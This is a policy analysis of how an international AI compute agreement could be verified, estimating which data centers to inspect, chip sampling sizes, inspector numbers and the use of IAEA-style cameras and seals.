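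AI chips are more concentrated by owner than by location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone had about a quarter. The exact shares are uncertain because Epoch AI infers part of them from what Nvidia tells investors about its biggest customers. Still, an inspectorate could get most of its inventory data from these five companies.

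However, the owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, and Amazon's New Carlisle site serves Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, between 38% and 51% of the total then running. Checking a chip's location involves its owner, but checking its use would also involve the tenant, and Epoch says it often cannot identify tenants.

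The evidence on how computing power is divided among countries is poor. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* takes 482 clusters from Epoch's database and finds 77.6% of their computing power in the United States and 10.8% in China. This could easily understate China's share, because less information about Chinese sites is public. Only three of the 86 sites that Epoch covered in September were Chinese, and Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to limits on what researchers can verify from outside. But Chinese sites also seem to be smaller. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

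America's share may shrink. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that North America's share of the power planned for proposed sites above 100 MW fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026. The combined share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%.

This geography creates a political problem for any list that ranks sites by size. Most of the hundred largest sites would be American, so the United States would host most of the inspections under an agreement meant to bind China as well. Negotiators might have to set a lower threshold for China or agree on equal numbers of sites in each country. Either choice would add smaller data centers that a ranking by size would leave out.

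### From a limit on training to a number of chips

Agreements to limit AI usually start from the amount of computation used to train a model, whereas inspectors need to know which buildings to visit. The link between them is a short formula:

> chips needed = total operations ÷ (peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds available)

A training run of 10^25 operations that has to finish in 90 days would need about 3,200 H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real training might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14, so over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) each chip would complete about 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

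The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

- In 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch believes most frontier training now uses, an H100's peak speed is nearly twice as high. At the same 40%, about 1,600 chips would be enough.
- A developer willing to wait a year could manage with about 800 chips in 16-bit arithmetic.
- A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives 10^26 as the rough scale of recent frontier training.

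To decide which sites to inspect under a treaty that limits operations, the parties therefore have to agree on the limit, on how long a violator might be willing to run the chips, and on how efficiently it could run them.

### How many sites each threshold would catch

The number of sites a threshold covers depends on how compute is distributed outside the largest data centers, and there is little data on that. The estimates here rest on the simple assumption that the largest 100 sites hold 46% of the world's compute, the next 900 hold half of what remains, and the next 9,000 hold half of what remains after that.

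If sizes also fall smoothly down the ranking, the 100th site has about 57,000 H100-equivalents, the 1,000th about 2,900 and the 10,000th about 140. The first figure looks plausible, since the smallest sites on Epoch's list have under 50 MW. The other two are guesses based on an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

The compute outside Epoch's list gives a firmer upper limit. It totals about 19 million H100-equivalents, enough for at most 1,900 sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents each. The table adds the 100 largest sites to this limit.

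| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Where it comes from | Estimated sites | Upper limit | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 10^26 operations in 90 days | 160 | 700 | 53% |
| 10,000 | Size that satellites detect reliably | 400 | 2,000 | 64% |
| 3,200 | 10^25 operations in 90 days | 900 | 6,000 | 72% |
| 750 | Planned US licensing rule | 2,800 | 25,000 | 80% |
| 16 | MIRI's draft treaty | 50,000 | 1.2 million | 92% |

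Baker and colleagues have in mind clusters of thousands of chips. On the same assumption, a threshold of 10,000 chips would cover about 400 sites and a threshold of 1,000 about 2,200, so the workload could vary by a factor of more than five depending on where in the thousands the threshold is set.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), would prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many universities and medium-sized companies can afford. Nvidia's most common Blackwell system is a rack of 72 chips, each more powerful than an H100, so a single rack would be more than four times the limit.

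Owners above the limit would have to bring their chips under monitoring, and many would presumably sell them or move them to a large data center that already had inspectors. The number of monitored sites could then fall well below today's number of clusters, so the treaty would not necessarily require 50,000 inspected sites. The work would shift to supervising the move and checking that nobody had kept chips back.

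If chips stay where they are, lowering the threshold brings quickly diminishing returns. Lowering it from 3,200 to 750 would triple the number of sites but add only about 8 percentage points of the world's compute. Lowering it further to 16 would multiply the number of sites by another 18 and add 12 more points. Costs would rise a little more slowly than the number of sites because small sites take less time to inspect, but each one would still require a trip, a declaration and someone to read it.

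### Narrow, middle and wide coverage

The remaining cost estimates use three illustrative cases: the largest 100, 1,000 and 10,000 sites. The ranges come from Epoch's confidence interval for its coverage and keep the same assumption about smaller sites. The last column shows how long the largest uninspected site would take to train a model using 10^25 operations, again assuming H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

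| Case | Sites | Share of world compute | Range | Largest site left out (H100-equivalents) | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 | 46% | 30–79% | 57,000 | 5 days |
| Middle | 1,000 | 73% | 65–90% | 2,900 | 100 days |
| Wide | 10,000 | 87% | 83–95% | 140 | Nearly 6 years |

Only the narrow share comes from data on real sites, and it may be slightly low. Epoch mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and may have missed some large new ones, so the true top 100 probably holds a bit more compute than Epoch's 99 sites. The middle share is less certain because it depends on how much of the remaining compute the next 900 sites hold. It would be 64% if they held a third and 87% if they held three-quarters.

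More than 1,400 sites are under IAEA safeguards. Middle coverage would involve somewhat fewer, and wide coverage about seven times as many.

The size of the largest uninspected site is a better guide to what a violator could do than the share of compute left uninspected, because one operator at one location could use that site without any elaborate scheme. Narrow coverage leaves out 19 million H100-equivalents in total, more than the whole world had running at the end of 2025. The largest site it leaves out could break a 10^25 limit in a working week, while the largest left out under middle coverage would need more than three months.

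### Would a short list be enough?

The argument for inspecting only a short list of sites is that compute is concentrated. If an agreement restricts only the largest training runs, inspectors can ignore buildings too small for one. On the assumptions above, about 160 sites could each perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, and a few companies own most of them. There is little sign that compute is dispersing. The size of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, the same pace as the world's total stock of compute. In Epoch's June schedule, Meta's Hyperion site reaches 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

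Covering only the largest sites could miss a training run split across several smaller ones. Ostrovsky expects that power limits at single sites will not deter AI companies, because they could link several data centers with fiber-optic cable and train one model across them. Data Center Richness describes training across multiple buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry. If the links did not slow them down, ten sites with 3,200 H100s each could together match the 32,000 chips needed for a 10^26 run, and none would appear on a list of the largest 100.

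It is less clear how far a violator could take splitting training across sites. Training with 10^25 operations in 90 days, with no more than 16 H100s in any one place, would require about 200 clusters and about $100 million worth of chips at 2025 prices. If slow connections halved the chips' efficiency, both figures would double. A government could afford that. But both sources describe fast links between large campuses, not hundreds of small rooms coordinating over ordinary connections. The evidence gives much more reason to worry about a few medium-sized sites working together than about hundreds of tiny ones.

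One response is to define the threshold by the number of chips that work together, wherever they are. Ten linked sites of 3,200 chips would then count as one cluster of 32,000. This closes the gap in principle, but an inspector who visits one building cannot easily tell what its chips are connected to, so inspectors would need evidence from network equipment or operators' contracts. The system would also have to cover many more sites, if only to confirm that they were not linked.

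Inspecting only the leading AI companies would not be enough either. At the end of 2025, inspectors who followed only the five developers with the most compute would have missed roughly half or more of the world's running compute, which belonged to other users.

A short list of sites therefore seems defensible for a cap near the current frontier, as long as inspectors have some way to detect linked sites. A limit of 10^25 operations seems to require at least something close to middle coverage. For much lower limits, visiting every site would be impractical, and an inspectorate would have to rely on tracking chips from the factory and on restrictions on where owners may keep them.

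Growth would make any of these choices outdated within a year or two. If every site tripled in size annually and the threshold stayed at 3,200 H100-equivalents, the number of sites above it would rise from about 900 to about 2,100 after one year and 4,900 after two. The parties could triple the threshold each year to keep the workload steady, but as algorithms improved, inspections would miss increasingly capable models.

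The three cases fix the number of sites, which keeps the workload steady but allows the data centers left uncovered to get larger. After one more year of tripling, the largest data center outside narrow coverage would have about 170,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 100,000 at Colossus 1, the world's largest AI data center in September 2024.

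## Working out the number of inspections and inspectors

The number of inspectors a compute agency needs depends on what they do at each site and how many chips they check there. The steps of a visit have to come from proposals, and the most complete is the procedure Avellar and Grunewald wrote for US export checks.

### A visit from start to finish

An inspection starts with the operator's declaration. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests a "hardware inventory report" modeled on the itemized list of material that nuclear facilities send to the IAEA. It would cover chips, the processors that host them, memory, storage, networking hardware and cooling systems. Before traveling to the site, inspectors would compare the report with shipping and receiving logs. Export filings alone would not be enough, because they add up everything ever shipped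 to a customer and don't show what a site holds today.

When inspectors arrive, they check the identity of whoever is showing them around. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that a defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want operators to send the names and credentials of all their representatives in advance.

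The inspectors then walk through the halls, count the racks and compare them with the rack map. This check is crude, but it can expose a large shortfall quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats such visits as something governments could begin immediately if they had access to the buildings. At this stage, inspectors can also work out how much power the declared chips should draw and compare it with what the site actually draws, as the same paper explains. An unexplained excess might mean undeclared chips, which checking serial numbers on the declared list would not reveal.

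Inspectors then check the serial numbers of chips picked at random from the declaration. They should pick the chips only after the operator has submitted the declaration, so that nobody can prepare the right racks in advance. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that manufacturers often burn the number into the chip, where inspectors can read it physically or through software. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimates that each chip would take under 10 minutes of staff time. None of the other proposals gives a time for any step. The CNAS figure assumes that owners mail chips to an office where staff have a scanner and a camera ready. In a data hall, the inspector has to find the right rack and wait for a technician, so 10 minutes is probably optimistic.

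Inspectors open a smaller number of servers to look for replicas, altered labels and signs of tampering. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then requesting a cryptographically signed reply from a running chip, which takes longer but is harder to fake. If chips also record their activity, Shavit would have inspectors read those records and check that nobody has damaged the recording mechanism. Shavit argues that most attacks on a chip's hardware leave physical damage that would be very hard to hide. Inspectors would not destroy chips to examine them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level framework for AI audits whose top level includes destructive testing, and the framework's developers consider that level not yet feasible.

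Inspectors have to avoid learning the operator's secrets during a visit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) warns that countries may see on-site inspections as a threat to privacy and sovereignty. A location check doesn't require access to models, data or code, so operators could cover screens and keep inspectors off the network. Operators who don't want inspectors in the building could send the selected servers, without their storage drives, to a neutral site, as Shavit proposes. Krawec would keep the inventories confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations.

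Finally, inspectors photograph the equipment and write a report on the chips they verified and any discrepancies they found. Avellar and Grunewald want the photographs to include the time and location. A military site might refuse this, so the parties would have to settle such details before the first visit.

### How many chips to check

Checking every chip in a large data center with 100,000 chips would take one inspector more than nine years at 10 minutes per chip. Checking a random sample is much faster and can still detect a large loss with high probability.

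Suppose that the list contains N chips, of which d are missing or fake, and that inspectors check n chips at random. Each missing chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping it. The chance that all d escape is roughly (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. If β is the chance of overlooking the loss that the inspectorate is willing to accept, then:

> (1 − n/N)^d = β
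>
> n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing and β is 5%, n is about 300. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Accepting a 10% chance of failure would reduce the sample to 230, and allowing only 1% would raise it to about 460.

The formula is an approximation, because each missing chip that escapes detection slightly changes the odds for the others. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* reports that the IAEA also approximates the exact probability when it decides how many items to sample. The error here is tiny, as an exact calculation for the 100,000 chips gives 298.

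For the data center with 20,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that all its chips are H100s, inspectors would need to check 60 chips to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,000. Reading 60 serial numbers at 10 minutes each takes 10 hours, a small part of the 12 field days assumed for each visit there. The 60 chips should be in 60 different servers, because H100s usually come eight to a server and someone who diverts them would probably take whole servers. Checking all eight chips in each of eight servers would cover 64 chips but give inspectors much less information.

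For the smaller sample, inspectors open 15 servers and examine one chip in each, which gives them only about a 53% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 well-made replicas. Four such visits a year would raise the chance to 95% if the replicas stayed in place all year and the inspectors chose a new random sample each time.

The calculation also assumes that every chip counts equally. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that the IAEA's formula makes the same assumption about nuclear items, and that the assumption is usually wrong to some extent. Somebody who wants the computing power of 1,000 H100s would need only 500 chips that are twice as fast. To detect that in a data center with 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to check about 600, double the original sample. They could reduce the extra work by sampling the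 fastest chips more heavily.

### Why the detection goal sets the workload

The detection goal is the smallest loss that inspectors are supposed to find. For a β of 5%, the formula is close to a simple rule:

> chips to check ≈ 3 × chips on the list ÷ chips missing

A sample of 300 chips is enough to detect whether 1% of the stock is missing, whether the stock is a single data center's or the whole world's. But if the goal is to detect a fixed number of missing chips, the sample has to grow with the stock.

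| Missing chips to detect | 100,000 chips listed | 1 million listed | 20 million listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 590,000 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 300 | 6,000 |

The last column is close to today's situation, since the world probably has between 14 million and 23 million accelerators in operation. That range spans less than a factor of two, while the sizes of loss that inspectors might be asked to detect differ by a factor of thousands. MIRI's draft treaty would allow at most 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and finding 16 missing H100s among 20 million chips would take a sample of about 3.4 million. Epoch AI has collected allegations of diverted or missing chips that add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A random sample of about 200 chips would probably detect a loss that large if the missing chips were all H100s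 and appeared on the list.

For nuclear material, the goal has a physical basis, since the IAEA wants to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for one bomb. The nearest equivalent for chips is the number needed for a prohibited training run. On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10^25 operations in 90 days would require about 3,200 H100s, and inspectors would have to sample about 19,000 of 20 million chips to detect that that many were missing. A run of 10^26 operations would require ten times as many chips, so the sample would be only about 1,900. The negotiated limit on training would therefore determine most of the inspectors' workload.

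The goal also has to cover timing, because a sample shows only where the chips are at the time of the check. If a violator could complete a run in 90 days, inspectors would need a new sample at least every quarter, so a sample of 60,000 chips would mean at least 240,000 checks a year.

A very low goal may also be unrealistic because even honest operators make mistakes in their records, lose parts and forget to report repairs. If one record in 1,000 were wrong, a list of 20 million chips would have 20,000 innocent errors, 20 times the number of stolen chips the inspectors were looking for. A sample of 60,000 would include about 60 of these errors and, on average, three stolen chips. Inspectors would have to investigate all of them, probably with more visits. The error rate is invented, but the problem would arise at any plausible rate.

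### What the published calculations assume

Shavit's 2023 paper contains the best-known estimate of how many inspectors the world would need. The estimate covers checking how chips are used as well as where they are. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to find at least one that had taken part in a prohibited run.

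The calculation resembles the sampling formula above:

1. Dividing the operations in a prohibited run by what one chip can do during the run gives the minimum number of chips that took part.
2. Dividing that by the total stock gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip was one of them.
3. Because chips save records only now and then, Shavit multiplies this by the chance that the chip saved at least one during the monitoring period.
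4. The result determines how many chips inspectors must examine to reach the desired chance of success.

Shavit assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and wants a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. This requires about 232,000 samples a year. If one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, about 232 inspectors could do this, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. Shavit concludes that a bureaucracy about the size of the IAEA could monitor training on that scale.

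The scenario was set several years in the future, but the world has already roughly reached its scale. Its ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, equal 30 million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than the estimated 35 million now in operation. Scaling Shavit's figure to 35 million gives about 270 inspectors.

However, the estimate leaves out much of the work, because Shavit counts the inspectors but not their support staff. The guarantee applies only to runs that reach at least twice the limit. Above all, the guarantee requires chips with reliable recording features. Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack these features and that owners might not be able to add them later.

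The assumption that each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year looks reasonable, at least for location checks. An inspector who spent about 51 days a year in the field, the IAEA average, would have to check about 20 chips per field day. At 10 minutes per chip, that would take a little over three hours. Shavit expects the figure to be easiest to reach if owners bring the chips to a central place.

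Two later proposals apply random sampling to smuggling. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) estimates that 5,000 inspections a year would give the US government more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. CNAS calculates that inspectors would need to check 229 chips out of 1 million to have 90% confidence of detecting that 10,000 were missing. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 checks a year. If 10,000 were missing from 10 million chips, it would take about 5,000 a year.

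For the same 10 million chips, Shavit's estimate is almost 50 times the CNAS estimate, almost entirely because their goals differ. A 30-day run of 10^25 operations would need only about 1,300 of the faster chips Shavit assumes, nearly eight times fewer than the 10,000 chips to be found in the CNAS calculation. Shavit also aims to find them within one month instead of six. Together, these differences account for a factor of about 48.

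Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* asks for more than either of the smuggling proposals. It aims for a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of any randomly chosen chip within six months. Private auditors would make about 70 inspections a month for every million chips, going more often to sites that hold more of them. At each inspection, an auditor would visit a data center, check the number of servers, and look closely at a few. For 17.5 million chips, this would mean about 14,700 visits a year, roughly 10 times the number of end-use checks that BIS, the US export-control agency, makes for all controlled goods. If each visit took four field days, auditors would need about 59,000 field days a year.

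Applying that rate worldwide probably overstates the work. Grunewald's estimate is for exported chips, but much of the world's stock is in very large American data centers, where one visit covers more chips.

### From visits to inspectors

Sampling determines how many chips inspectors have to check, but staffing depends more on how often inspectors visit each site, how many of them go and how long they stay. The assumptions below for the three coverage cases give large sites more attention, because more chips could disappear from them between visits.

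| | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Visits per site each year | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Inspectors per visit | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Days per visit | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Field days per year** | **14,400** | **36,000** | **40,000** |
| **Inspectors needed** | **280** | **710** | **780** |

The last row shows the field days divided by 51, the IAEA's average per inspector. Narrow coverage would need about as many inspectors as the IAEA has for all the world's declared nuclear facilities. Each of the 100 sites under narrow coverage would receive 144 field days a year, compared with about 10 at an average nuclear site.

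Wide coverage costs only slightly more than middle coverage because the visits are rarer and shorter, but this makes it weaker at the world's largest data centers, which two inspectors would visit for two days a year. An agency that kept the monthly visits to the top 100 sites and the quarterly visits to the next 900, and added yearly visits to the other 9,000, would need 82,800 field days and about 1,620 inspectors.

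The visits seem long enough for the sampling at most sites. Under narrow coverage, the average site would have about 80,000 chips, and detecting 1,000 missing chips would take a sample of about 240. Reading their serial numbers would take 40 hours, or five of the 12 field days in each visit. Colossus 2 is an exception. If its chips average two H100-equivalents each, it has about 740,000 chips and would need a sample of 2,200, which would take 46 field days to check. The agency could send a larger team, aim to detect 10,000 missing chips instead of 1,000, or spread the sample over the year's visits and wait longer for a result.

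Inspectors would spend more time travelling to small sites than sampling chips there. The 9,000 smallest sites under wide coverage would have about 270 chips each, so no single site could lose 1,000. To detect a loss of 1,000 chips across the whole group, inspectors would have to check only about 7,300 chips, fewer than one per site.

Inspecting a random sample of the small sites would save money, but the sample would have to be large. Someone could get 1,000 chips by emptying four small sites, and inspectors would need to visit about 4,700 to have a 95% chance of visiting at least one of those four. Visiting this many would reduce the staff needed for wide coverage from 780 inspectors to about 450, with no loss of assurance about thefts on this scale. Each small site would also have a better-than-even chance of being inspected each year.

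The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Inspectors needed | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 280 | 710 | 780 |
| 100 field days per inspector | 140 | 360 | 400 |
| Half as many visits | 140 | 350 | 390 |
| One more day per visit | 380 | 940 | 1,180 |

Raising the number of field days per inspector is the most promising way to save money. A compute inspector who lived near a group of data centers could plausibly spend 100 days a year inside them, particularly if other staff did most of the office work. Spending on those staff would then rise, so the saving would be smaller than it appears from the table.

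Each visit could easily take an extra day, since none of the published proposals allows time for escorts or security checks. Shavit recommends that companies start practicing inspections with governments and nonprofits, partly to get better estimates of the cost. A few dozen trial visits would probably improve the figures in these tables more than any further calculation.

Inspectors could avoid many trips by having owners send them the chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. CNAS estimates that one person could handle up to 1,000 mailed chips a year. Checking a yearly sample of 60,000 would then take about 60 people, far fewer than any of the schemes that rely on visits. But inspectors would learn nothing about the rest of the data center from a mailed chip, and the receiving offices would need secure storage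 and staff who can recognize a replica. An international agency would also need its own offices or permission to use someone else's.

### Staying at the site

An inspectorate could keep people at a data center permanently instead of making visits. Filling one post day and night takes 8,760 hours a year. Someone who works 220 eight-hour days covers 1,760 of them, so each post needs about five people.

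The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a Cold War precedent. Under the treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. At five people per post, a team of 30 could fill six posts around the clock.

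| Permanent staff | 100 sites | 1,000 sites | 10,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post per site | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Six posts per site | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

Even one post at each of the top 100 sites would take almost twice as many people as monthly visits. One person could not watch a campus with several buildings and loading docks, so the requirement is probably closer to the second row. Permanent presence is not feasible for 1,000 sites or more.

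Stationing inspectors at the gate would also let them see chips leave. Between monthly visits, an operator has several weeks to remove servers and replace them with copies. Inspectors at the gate would notice the trucks, as they did in Votkinsk. They would be much less useful for checking what the chips do, since a prohibited training run doesn't require trucks to enter or leave the site.

Permanent presence makes the most sense at a handful of sites. Stationing teams of 30 at each of the five largest data centers would take 150 people and cover almost 14% of the world's AI compute. Keeping inspectors on site might also suit short periods of high risk, such as the months when servers arrive every day to fill a new building.

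### The staff behind the inspectors

If a compute agency had the IAEA's ratio of 870 safeguards staff to 275 inspectors, it would have about 890 staff for narrow coverage, 2,230 for middle coverage and 2,480 for wide coverage. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* puts the staff of BIS at fewer than 600, so the agency in the middle case would be almost four times as large.

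The ratio may be too high for an agency that only checks where chips are, because it would need no laboratories. If one other employee per inspector were enough, the staff totals would be about 560, 1,420 and 1,560. The main groups of other employees would be registry staff, analysts and technical specialists, and the size of each group would depend on different factors.

Registry staff keep the list of chips up to date as owners buy, sell, move and scrap them. CNAS thinks three people in a central office could run a registry and sampling program for exported chips, with one more in each of 30 regional offices to check chips that arrive by mail. This is a useful lower limit because the program would rely on owners to report changes and would leave investigations to other parts of the US government.

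An international agency would also have to read the declarations. If an analyst took two days to compare each one with shipping records, and operators submitted a new one before every visit, narrow coverage would need about 11 full-time analysts, middle coverage 36 and wide coverage 91. The two-day reading time is invented, but small sites would create office work even when visits are short. Avellar and Grunewald expect language models to automate much of the document review, although people would still have to look into whatever the software flagged.

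Sampling can reduce the paperwork too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that international inspectors check a limited sample of sales records and leave the complete review to national authorities. This works only if the inspectors choose the sample themselves and can detect when a country's records are incomplete.

Other analysts would search for undeclared chips. Krawec reports that IAEA software collects news, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day, and that each analyst spends between five minutes and an hour a day sorting the results for their assigned countries. Collecting and sorting public information therefore takes little staff time, but judging whether it points to a hidden data center takes much longer. The number of people needed for that depends on how many countries have the power supplies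 and the money to build one.

Technical specialists would maintain the scanners, test whether chips' signed replies can be faked, and update the inspection methods as new chips appear. A small agency would need almost as many specialists as a large one, because both would inspect the same range of hardware.

Governments could move some of this work to private companies. Under Grunewald's proposal, importers would hire accredited auditors, and BIS would need only 6 to 14 people to supervise them. Inspectors and analysts would still be needed, but accounting firms or testing companies would employ them, and chip buyers would pay for them.

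### Recruitment, training and pay

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers working on frontier AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have few private employers to choose from, but AI companies would compete for many of the people an AI inspectorate wanted.

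How serious this is depends on what the inspectors have to do. Counting racks, reading serial numbers and recognizing fake servers takes the skills of a data-center technician or an equipment auditor, which frontier AI companies don't pay millions for. The firms Grunewald has in mind as auditors, such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, already employ large numbers of people to inspect goods and equipment. An inspectorate that checks location could probably recruit most of its staff at close to IAEA salaries.

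Checking how chips are used would be harder to staff. The agency would need people who can tell whether an operator's account of a training run is plausible, and those people could instead work for the companies being inspected. Twenty engineers at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, as much as 77 to 125 inspectors on the existing scale. The agency could afford that, but it might be harder to justify paying a few employees four times as much as their colleagues, and international organizations have little freedom to depart from common salary scales.

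Turnover increases the number of staff an agency needs. The OPCW limits employment to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already causes it to lose expertise. With the same limit, a compute agency would lose at least a seventh of its inspectors each year, or about 100 of the 710 it would have under middle coverage. If training their replacements took six months, around 50 people would be in training at any time and unavailable for visits. Even experienced inspectors would need regular courses, because they would meet new types of chips every year or two.

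The first few years would be the hardest because the agency would have no experienced inspectors to train the others. It would help to start with only the largest sites. The agency could hire about 280 inspectors for them, learn how long visits really take, and then decide whether it needs several hundred more.

An agreement between only the United States and China might not use an international agency. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms-control treaties and found that countries inspected each other directly in 95% of the bilateral cases. Each government would then recruit and train its own inspectors. China would probably need the larger team, because most of the largest sites are American. Both would need people with the right technical skills whom the other government was willing to admit to its most valuable data centers.

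## Using cameras, seals and remote monitoring in place of visits

The IAEA leaves equipment at some sites to record what happens between visits, so its inspectors can spend less time there. A compute inspectorate could do the same, although a data center is much busier than a store of used nuclear fuel.

### What the IAEA installs

Refuelling a light-water reactor, the most common type, can take weeks. The IAEA records the work with cameras and radiation detectors instead of keeping inspectors there throughout, and inspectors later check whether the operator did what it declared. The cameras take still pictures, which use less battery power than film and are easier to analyze, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2016). Software picks out movement in the images before inspectors review them. Because cameras cannot detect radiation, the agency also installs unattended sensors that measure radiation,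 temperature and flow.

Seals show whether anyone has opened a container or a piece of equipment. The IAEA verified 26,000 of them in 2023. Inspectors had to send the older passive seals to headquarters for checking, but they can check the new model on the spot. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had also installed laser curtains at five facilities. These detect anything that enters a storage area, so inspectors don't need a separate seal on every cask of fuel.

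In 2024 the IAEA had 1,359 cameras working or ready for use at 231 facilities, about six per facility. It collected 1,927 streams of data remotely from 167 facilities. With remote transmission, inspectors don't have to travel to collect recordings, and staff at headquarters can see when equipment is starting to fail. But only about a sixth of the 1,388 sites under safeguards that year had cameras.

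Between July 2024 and June 2025, the IAEA's surveillance, measurement and sealing systems exceeded 99.9% availability, which the agency attributes to backup components and preventive maintenance. The agency calculates availability from the number of failures per use, so the figure means less than one failure per 1,000 uses. The figure doesn't measure how many hours of recording are lost when a system fails.

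Reviewing the images still takes inspectors a lot of time. The IAEA has authorized deep-learning software for this at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. It says the software substantially reduces review time but gives no figure.

### How many field days the equipment saves

The IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010, which is about 2% of the roughly 14,000 days inspectors now spend in the field each year. At 5,000 euros per field day, the saving would be worth about 1.4 million euros, compared with the 25 million euros the agency spends on instruments. The estimate is old, and the instruments do many other jobs, but it suggests that transmitting data saves few trips.

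More recent totals don't show a saving either. In 2022 the IAEA monitored 159 facilities remotely and spent 14,066 days in the field. In 2024 it monitored 167 remotely and spent 14,777 days in the field. Verification activities averaged about 4.7 field days each in both years. Inspectors may have used any time the equipment saved for other checks, and the total might have risen further without it.

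The saving looks much larger if the alternative is to have an inspector always on site. Keeping one there day and night takes five people, who would cost 730,000 euros a year at the IAEA's average staff cost. Cameras let the agency follow a refuelling without paying for nearly that much staff time.

Random timing can also make each visit more effective. If an operator knows that inspectors come every three months, it can remove chips the day after a visit and return them before the next one. Four visits a year on random days would have a 29% chance of detecting a 30-day absence. For a 90-day absence, the chance would be only 68%, whereas visits at fixed three-month intervals would almost certainly detect it. An inspectorate could combine the two approaches by visiting at a random time in each quarter, but it would have to keep inspectors ready to travel at short notice. The IAEA calls better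 randomization and advanced technology key to keeping safeguards effective and efficient.

### Equipping one large data center

The imagined data center would hold its 20,000 H100s in 2,500 servers of eight chips each, with four servers to a rack and 625 racks in all. Inspectors would visit twice a year and spend 12 field days there each time.

Cameras are most valuable at the doors and loading bays. Stealing 1,000 chips would mean taking out 125 servers, and cameras would show the crates leaving but not what was in them. An operator could claim that the chips were broken and going back to the manufacturer. But 1,000 would far exceed the site's normal repairs, and inspectors would notice if they compared the images with repair records. A thief might still escape notice by taking a few chips at a time, using an exit without a camera, blocking a lens or feeding in false images.

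Seals on the racks would show that somebody had opened a door but not what they did inside. An operator could announce a repair and swap working chips for replicas, or get into the rack through an unsealed side panel. Chips could also do prohibited work without anyone breaking a seal.

Automatic serial-number checks would be faster than reading labels by hand. Servers can report which chips they contain, and a collector on the site's management network could gather the reports every day. If the reports were accurate, inspectors would know about a missing chip by the next morning. But the operator controls the servers' software and could make it report chips that were no longer there. Cryptographically signed replies from the chips would make false reports much harder to produce.

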